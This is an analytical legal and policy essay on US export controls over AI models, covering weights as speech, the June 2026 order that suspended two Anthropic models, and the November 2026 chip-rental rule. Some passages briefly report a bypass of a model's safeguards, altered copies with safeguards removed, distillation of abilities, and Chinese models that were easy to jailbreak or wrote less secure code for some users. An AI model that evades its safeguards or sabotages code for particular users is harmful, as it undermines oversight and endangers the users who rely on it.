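In one such case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. A year later, in a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied to code but still upheld an order against distributing the program. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. Even a court that accepted weights as speech could therefore uphold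 a limit on publishing them.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that these cases do not help developers who want to publish weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can read a small model's source code, but even an expert who looks at its weights sees only a list of numbers. People distribute weights so that computers can run them, which makes weights more like object code than source code. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that a padlock is not speech, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise everything would be speech, including a bank robbery, because everything conveys information about itself.

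He also considers the argument that weights are a kind of scientific data, which courts may protect even if nobody can read it unaided. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and rarely to study the world.

The opposite argument rests on the rights of people who make and use models. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, including the output of an AI model. It adds that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. The Supreme Court protected editorial choices of this kind in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. If a model embodies such choices, a ban on distributing its weights restricts expression, much as a ban on distributing a video game would. The Abundance Institute's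 *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the Commerce Department, likewise argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He agrees that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and that people may have a right to use AI models. In 2024 he thought this right did little to protect open weights, because most people used closed models over the internet. That argument has been weaker since June 2026, when a letter from BIS led Anthropic to shut off two closed models for all its customers, including Americans. Users who depend on a company's servers have no protection from such an order. Researchers who want to examine or modify a model also need its weights. Rozenshtein still has the stronger argument about the numbers themselves, but a rule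 against publishing them could violate the rights of people who want to run them.

Mark and Scher (2025), who favor strict limits, reach a similar view in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify restrictions on open releases as a prior restraint. Courts allow some systems of advance permission, as they did with film censorship in the 1960s, but only with procedural safeguards. The safeguards Mark and Scher list for AI are clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government.

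In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposed in October that the government include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, without waiting for the courts. He writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech. If a court decided that they are, a licensing system with these protections might survive, but one without them would fail.

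BIS's present methods would fare badly in a constitutional challenge, which ECRA still allows even though it exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. An is-informed letter need not be public or follow any published standard. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on super intelligence, has said the administration would likely use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". It also warns that a government could use such powers against a company whose models it considers "too woke". A judge would closely examine a license refusal made for that reason, whatever the legal status of weights.

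### The 2024 consultation

In February 2024, before the government had placed export controls on any model weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested comments on advanced models with widely available weights. The NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. President Biden had ordered a review of these models in his October 2023 executive order on AI.

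Supporters of controls were cautious. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that open weights undermine the chip controls, because a Chinese company can download a model that it lacks the chips to train. It called for a BIS strategy covering everything from chipmaking to weights. But it saw a case for keeping foreign developers dependent on American models, and suggested allowing the spread of models that are near or slightly ahead of China's while holding back the most advanced ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare narrow controls on models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but did not ask it to impose them yet.

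On the other side, Microsoft said that developers should be free to choose how they release their models. The Software & Information Industry Association feared that controls would limit innovation without measurably reducing risk. G.S. Hans, a professor at Cornell Law School, warned that controls would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge based on the reasoning in Bernstein's case.

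NTIA reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. BIS left published weights out of its rule six months later.

Johns Hopkins asked whether models with similar risks are already available from sources that the United States and its allies cannot control. That question matters more now, and the answer depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones and on who makes the best open-weight models.

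### The gap between open and closed models

Chinese open-weight models are now months behind the best models. The U.S. government's AI testing center, CAISI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The National Law Review, which reports both estimates, suggested that Kimi K3 might be even closer.

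Amazon's December results show how much the gap depends on the task. Each cell gives the highest score in that group, out of 100. Amazon ran many of the tests itself, and the two marked "Amazon" use its own private tasks.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best current closed model | Best closed model of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) | 69.2 (GPT-5.5) |
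| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 20.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| AI SWE (coding, Amazon) | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) | 55.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) | 9.0 (Opus 4.8) |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon) | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) | 7.3 (GPT-5.5) |

Open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed models on the first two tests. The best closed models still score two to four times as high as open-weight models on scientific work and very long tasks. The best open-weight model beats the previous generation of closed models on all five tests.

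A license requirement for a model like Ergo is hard to justify. Ergo scores 38 on testing company Artificial Analysis's index and the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46.6, so refusing Ergo to a foreign buyer would mostly send that buyer to a stronger Chinese model. The case for requiring a license would be much stronger if an American company planned to publish something like Fable 5.2, which would give everyone abilities that no open-weight model has. Section 734.7 treats both releases the same way.

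### What controls can reach after release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Amazon's license for Ergo, for example, forbids users to remove the model's safeguards, but a day after the release Cornelißen reported that altered versions without them were already circulating on Hugging Face. Amazon can sue over a breach of the license, but it cannot recall the copies. Just Security also notes that export controls would do little about an American who misuses a model in the United States.

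Other parts of the EAR still apply, and some could serve as chokepoints, most obviously the controls on hardware. Cornelißen reports that Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s, and BIS requires a license to send either to China. But eight B200s fit in a single server, and users can shrink the weights further or try other chips. Chip controls therefore do more to limit how many copies of Ergo a Chinese company can run at once than to stop it from running one.

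A second possibility is private work built on public weights. If a company in Texas fine-tunes Ergo on its own engineering data and does not publish the new weights, it cannot send them to Huawei without a license. The regulations also bar Americans from knowingly supporting certain weapons programs and foreign military intelligence services, even with items outside the EAR. An American consultant who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit adapt Ergo could break the law without exporting anything that BIS controls.

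A model's output can also be controlled. According to Just Security, the EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to make a controlled item, whether a person or a model wrote it. The usual license rules therefore apply to a controlled part that an engineer designs with Ergo. Enforcement is harder if a foreigner runs the model on a computer abroad, because nothing leaves the United States.

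Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims and relying more on the companies that provide access to models. Few people own a server that can run Ergo, so many will use it through a cloud company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. That would catch careless users and those who can't afford their own servers, but not a foreign government with its own data center.

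### American companies that use Chinese models

Many American developers use Chinese models. In mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent.

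Downloading a Chinese open-weight model is not an export, and a company that runs it on its own servers sends nothing to China. But if an employee pastes a controlled chip design into the developer's chatbot hosted in China, that is an export and may require a license.

The law could also change after a company has built its product on a Chinese model. Lawfare describes reports that the Trump administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table" and has tied them to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

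An Entity List designation would restrict what Americans send to Moonshot, so companies could keep downloading its published weights. They would need a license to send it unpublished fine-tuned versions or confidential engineering advice. Sanctions could ban payments and contracts altogether, but they probably could not ban free downloads, because the sanctions statute protects informational materials.

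A milder idea is to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Treasury and White House officials had discussed this as part of a campaign to discourage such use. The administration had not adopted the idea. Two members of Congress had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about the Chinese models they use. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge of its AI models, said cloud customers were worried about a ban or a disclosure rule, according to ABC Money. Amazon has pitched Ergo partly as a way to avoid both.

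More than 230 companies and organizations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The version Microsoft (2026) published in August describes open weights as a way to give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but objects that the signatories went too far. It argues that open models pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use and that their developers should have to reduce those risks as the makers of closed models do.

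Some of the risks are technical. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese open-weight models were far easier than American ones to hijack or persuade to break their safety rules. Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Companies can test for such flaws before deploying a model, and fine-tuning may correct some of them, but they may miss flaws they didn't test for.

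Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Beijing's draft export controls could limit future releases of Chinese weights. A company that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it, but may have to look elsewhere for the next version.

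## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two closed-weight models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for Americans too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls against access to an AI model. The order lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on whether using a model over a network counts as an export.

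### The three letters

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important computer systems.

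A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models.

The first letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, the tool BIS had already used against Nvidia's H20 chip. Anthropic needed a license to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered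 an Indian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office and, because it also restricted destinations, an American tourist in Paris. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, Spencer Fane reports. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

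Pressure to reverse the order built quickly. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had evaluated other developers' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

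Lutnick sent two more letters before the end of the month.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | License required for every destination and every foreign person | Same |
| 26 June | No license for listed U.S. organizations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees | License still required |
| 30 June | No license required | No license required |

The second letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in its talks with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organizations it listed were all American companies that run or defend critical infrastructure, so Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer.

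The third letter withdrew the controls. Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It also trained an additional filter that it says stops the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter interrupts harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

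The department reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice or a hearing. The exact terms of the commitments remain private.

### Why the government acted

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else.

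The government presents the order as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An official gave Axios a similar account (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Another official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

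In his letter, Lutnick cited a more specific danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS under secretary, defended the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, does such assessments.

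Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company said the bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The U.S. government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic accepted that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse. It argued that recalling products over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

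No outsider can check how much the bypass unlocked, because the government has not published an evaluation and the comparison with other models comes from Anthropic. If the comparison is right, the order withheld something that foreigners could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer that BIS does not control. But the government also had to worry about later bypasses, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and only safeguards separate the public product from abilities that Anthropic had decided not to sell freely. A minor failure in the first few days was some evidence that worse ones might follow.

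The government's history with Anthropic made its motives look suspect. In February, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic was treated this way, and that the administration had until then boasted of its hands-off approach to American models.

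However, the government was also pressing at least one competitor. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The government did not have to send a letter, perhaps because OpenAI had just seen the effect of the one sent to Anthropic.

### The letter's two legal grounds

The first ground is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA. Reuters cites an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the Commerce Secretary place "interim controls" on emerging technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An is-informed letter is therefore the kind of measure Congress had in mind.

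But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified under subsection (a). Identifying it requires a regular interagency process, led by the President, that weighs how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would be effective. The process must also include a public comment period. The four House members asked whether the department had followed it. Fable 5 had been public for three days, which left no time for comments on the model itself.

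The department could have given two answers, both weak. It could have said that it had already consulted the public on the whole field in November 2018, when BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. But that notice only asked how BIS should identify such technologies. The department could also have argued that interim controls would be pointless if they had to wait for a comment period, but the statute provides for interim controls on technology that has already been through the process.

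Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. That may be true of these letters in general, but Section 4817 describes identification as a joint effort of several agencies and allows the Commerce Secretary to set the level of control "in coordination with" the secretaries of defense and state.

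The section also bars the Secretary from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the sanctions statute, where Congress protected informational materials. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats that protection as a limit on sanctions that the EAR lack. That is right about the regulations as a whole, but section 4817 applies the limit to controls on emerging technology. If Fable 5's answers are informational materials, the letter's first ground may not cover them. The protection has its own exception for some exports that the government controls for national security reasons, so the point is arguable either way.

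The letter's second ground is section 744.22 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under this section, BIS may inform a company that specific exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela, or in embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

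The section defines military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items. Using Fable 5 to repair a missile's guidance software would qualify, but using it to steal a ministry's email might not. But the section also covers risks from the intelligence services themselves, so it would apply to any use by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

Extending the restriction from that list of countries to every foreign person is much harder to justify. The government's best argument is that online accounts are easy to disguise. A Russian officer can sign up through a company in Portugal, so a rule limited to Russians would catch almost nobody. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive on similar grounds, since officials who fear a leak will stop access first and examine the technical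 evidence afterward. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

Still, the section refers to "specific exports", and a Portuguese hospital's account has no specific connection to any risk the letter described. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Under the section's stated policy, BIS presumes it will deny any license application, so it would probably have refused the hospital because of concerns about a Russian spy agency.

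### What did Anthropic export?

Even if both grounds were sound, BIS can require a license only for an export. The export could be the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model, and who needs a license depends on which of these counts.

| Person | If the export is the weights | If it is the answers | If it is access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian on a work visa who handles the weights at Anthropic | License | Only for answers containing controlled technology | License |
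| A translator in São Paulo who uses Fable 5 for contracts | No license | No license | License |
| A user in Hanoi whose answer contains technology that needs a license for Vietnam | No license | License | License |
| An American tourist in Paris | No license | Only for answers containing controlled technology | License |

The weights are the easiest to fit into the regulations, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". Because customers never receive the weights, a license requirement for them alone would have let the public service keep running from American servers. It would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

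Even for those engineers, the answer depends on whether weights count as technology or object code. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, so a company in Texas can let a foreign employee use a finished program that it would need a license to email abroad. BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 in 2025, which favors the government. But Rozenshtein's earlier paper on the First Amendment compared weights to object code. If that comparison also held in export law, Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States could have kept working with the weights without a license.

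The second theory concerns the model's answers, which can fall within the EAR's definition of technology. It avoids any dispute over whether a release occurred, because the user receives the answer. It also comes closest to what worried the government. Since 2022 the control list has covered technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defenses, but it exempts information shared to report and fix vulnerabilities.

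However, the theory can justify requiring a license only for answers that contain controlled technology. Sending a translated contract to São Paulo, for example, requires no license. Rozenshtein concludes that the department could defend a total ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The letter did not make that case. It named the two models but, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify the controlled items they would help anyone develop or use.

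The remaining reading, that the order controls access itself, is the closest to the letter's wording and the hardest to reconcile with the regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order stretches laws on technology transfers to cover "mere usage". Under the EAR, a release happens when inspecting an item reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when that person receives either one in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is a theoretical chance to get at the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees an answer, but none of the model's weights, code or architecture. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

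### The cloud opinions

In three advisory opinions, BIS had also told cloud companies that letting foreigners use a computer system remotely is generally not an export. An advisory opinion is the bureau's written answer to a company's question about how the rules apply.

The first, from January 2009, went to a company that had asked about customers who rent computing power to store data or run programs. BIS replied that supplying computing power is a service the EAR do not cover, as long as the supplier does not also send the customer controlled software or technology. A customer who uses the rented computers to send its own controlled data abroad may be exporting, but the cloud company is not. Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that this put the burden of compliance on the users. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the reasoning somewhat at odds with normal export rules, but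 BIS has kept to it.

In the second opinion, from January 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud company does not need deemed export licenses for foreign employees who administer its systems, even if they might come across a customer's controlled data, because the company is not the exporter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) then applied the 2009 reasoning to online stores whose customers use software "in the cloud" without downloading it. DeButts (2014) concluded that this completed the guidance for companies offering software as a service to customers abroad.

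Fable 5 most closely resembles the 2014 case, since the customer uses all of the software's features but never gets a copy. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on the opinions for years and that BIS still posts them on its website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

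The opinions leave the government some room to argue. In each, BIS answered one company's question about one arrangement, and it wrote all of them before any online service could produce a working design on request. The 2009 opinion also excluded providers that send customers controlled technology. A model that writes controlled technology for a foreign user arguably does that, but this argument again relies on the theory about answers, which doesn't cover the translator in São Paulo.

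### The distillation argument

The government could argue that giving a foreign competitor unlimited access to a model amounts to exporting it, only more slowly, because the competitor can distill the model by training its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way.

The reply in the Harvard essay relies on a comparison with object code. With slow, difficult work, a skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving a foreign employee object code as a release of the source code. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a model's answers.

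BIS's earlier treatment of distillation supports the same conclusion. Its 2025 rule on model weights accounted for training on another model's output but placed no new limits on using American models online. BIS had therefore addressed this kind of training without treating ordinary use as an export.

The comparison with object code is imperfect because reverse engineering a program mostly yields that program's instructions, while distillation can give a competitor a broad set of abilities it could not have trained on its own. Even so, the risk comes from customers who send questions in bulk. A developer can look for those accounts and close them, so the risk of distillation doesn't justify cutting off a hospital that asks a few hundred questions a day.

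### The lawsuit and the courts

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, had used Fable 5 to build and run its product and employed developers working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also said that no entry on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials. The control list argument was the weakest of the three, because BIS can use an is-informed letter for items that no entry describes.

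The case ended before a judge could consider any of this. Legion dropped it within days of the order's withdrawal, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the June letters may not be impartial.

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) had doubted that the order would survive a challenge, partly because the department had invoked its authority ad hoc. Ad hoc decisions are easier to defend in export control cases than almost anywhere else. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges overturn arbitrary or poorly explained decisions by most federal agencies, but ECRA exempts export control decisions from that review. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution or that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, though the second argument rarely succeeds.

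In 2022, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over allegations of forced labor. The company argued that ECRA does not allow listings for human rights reasons, but it had to show a clear violation of the statute, and the court found that it probably could not. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

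Legion would have faced the same test, since that appeals court's rulings bind the court where it sued. Its arguments about the meaning of "release" might well have failed, because BIS needed only a plausible reading. Its arguments from section 4817 were more promising, because the statute expressly bars the Secretary from controlling certain technology and requires a public comment period. Even if those arguments had succeeded, BIS could have relied on section 744.22 instead. A judge who rejected only the worldwide scope might have left the order in force for the listed countries.

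Anthropic's separate lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation had mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation, finding that it violated the company's constitutional rights. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld another version, which rests on a different statute.

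### Reactions abroad

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Under the June letter, a Japanese company could not query the two models, although it could have received a powerful model's weights without a license under the 2025 rule. By its terms, the letter also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reported that the sudden loss of access weakened the cyber defenses of American allies.

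According to the Congressional Research Service, the shutdown reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology. That reaction makes sense even for governments that agreed with Washington about the danger. A company in Lyon that had built its software on Fable 5 had no warning, and it could not apply for an exemption because the license requirement fell on Anthropic. A company in a country that had matched every U.S. control on chips would have been no better off. Spencer Fane now advises companies to address in their contracts the risk that the government shuts down a model, and to have a substitute ready. That advice matters more outside the United States.

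### Bills to create a regular process

The dispute ended without a rule that other developers could follow. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary control list entry, so that every developer would know the limit.

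Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models and described the June executive order as the framework for now. When a member asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer asks in *License to Model* (2026) how voluntary the scheme can be after what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler's answer suggests it is voluntary mainly in form. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the same hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

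None of the three main proposals in Congress for a regular process had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
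- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

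## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Five months after its order on Anthropic's models, BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips in data centers abroad, another kind of remote access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a license to supply such chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The rule limits who can train a large model but does not restrict the resulting weights. It also removed ECCN 4E091, the 2025 entry for weights.

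BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA to skip prior notice. The public has until 18 January 2027 to comment, and BIS could then revise the rule.

BIS (2026) also announced, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

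### The gap in the older controls

Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The regulation did not explain whether a chip in a Malaysian data center is "for" the Chinese company that rents it, and many companies assumed it was not. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers who could not buy the chips.

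BIS argues that a chip rented abroad is as dangerous as one in Beijing, because a company can train the same models on either. The new rule tightens controls on renting chips, smuggling them through third countries, and making Chinese-designed chips in foreign factories.

Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show this. Holland & Knight warns that designers based outside a group of partner countries, notably those in Israel, cannot obtain "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

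### When a supplier needs a license

The control on renting is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A supplier needs a license when all of these conditions are met:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, a server that contains such chips, or related software or technology. Most of the hardware is in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090.
- The item is going to a data center outside the United States.
- The data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is.
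- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, which under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability.

No license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. For example, BIS presumes that it will refuse to let a Chinese company buy the B300, one of Nvidia's strongest chips, but it will consider the application on its merits if the same company wants to rent a thousand B300s in Osaka.

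National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not by its terms cover renting them. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. Now that 4E091 is gone, the company would normally need no license to send the weights it trained there to China, unless a control on particular users or uses applies.

### How many chips cross the line

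Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group. BIS has not converted the threshold into numbers of chips, so suppliers calculate the number from the manufacturers' performance figures. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP. A data center can provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s, or 11,984,824 TPP, without triggering the control, but one more would bring the total to 12,000,656, past the threshold of 12,000,000.

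Newer chips cross the line in smaller numbers. The TPP figures in this table are National Law Review's approximations.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the line | Aggregate TPP at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 12,007,506 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 12,042,000 |
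| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 | 15,552,000 |

A Chinese company renting just under the limit of 12 million TPP would have at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old entry for weights, would take more than four years, and real training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed. Training with 10²⁴ operations would take about 15 days at peak speed. The limit thus rules out training the largest models but allows training smaller ones, fine-tuning, and running finished models. Amazon's Ergo, for example, needs at least eight B200s, so the 333 B200s that fit under the limit could run up to 41 copies.

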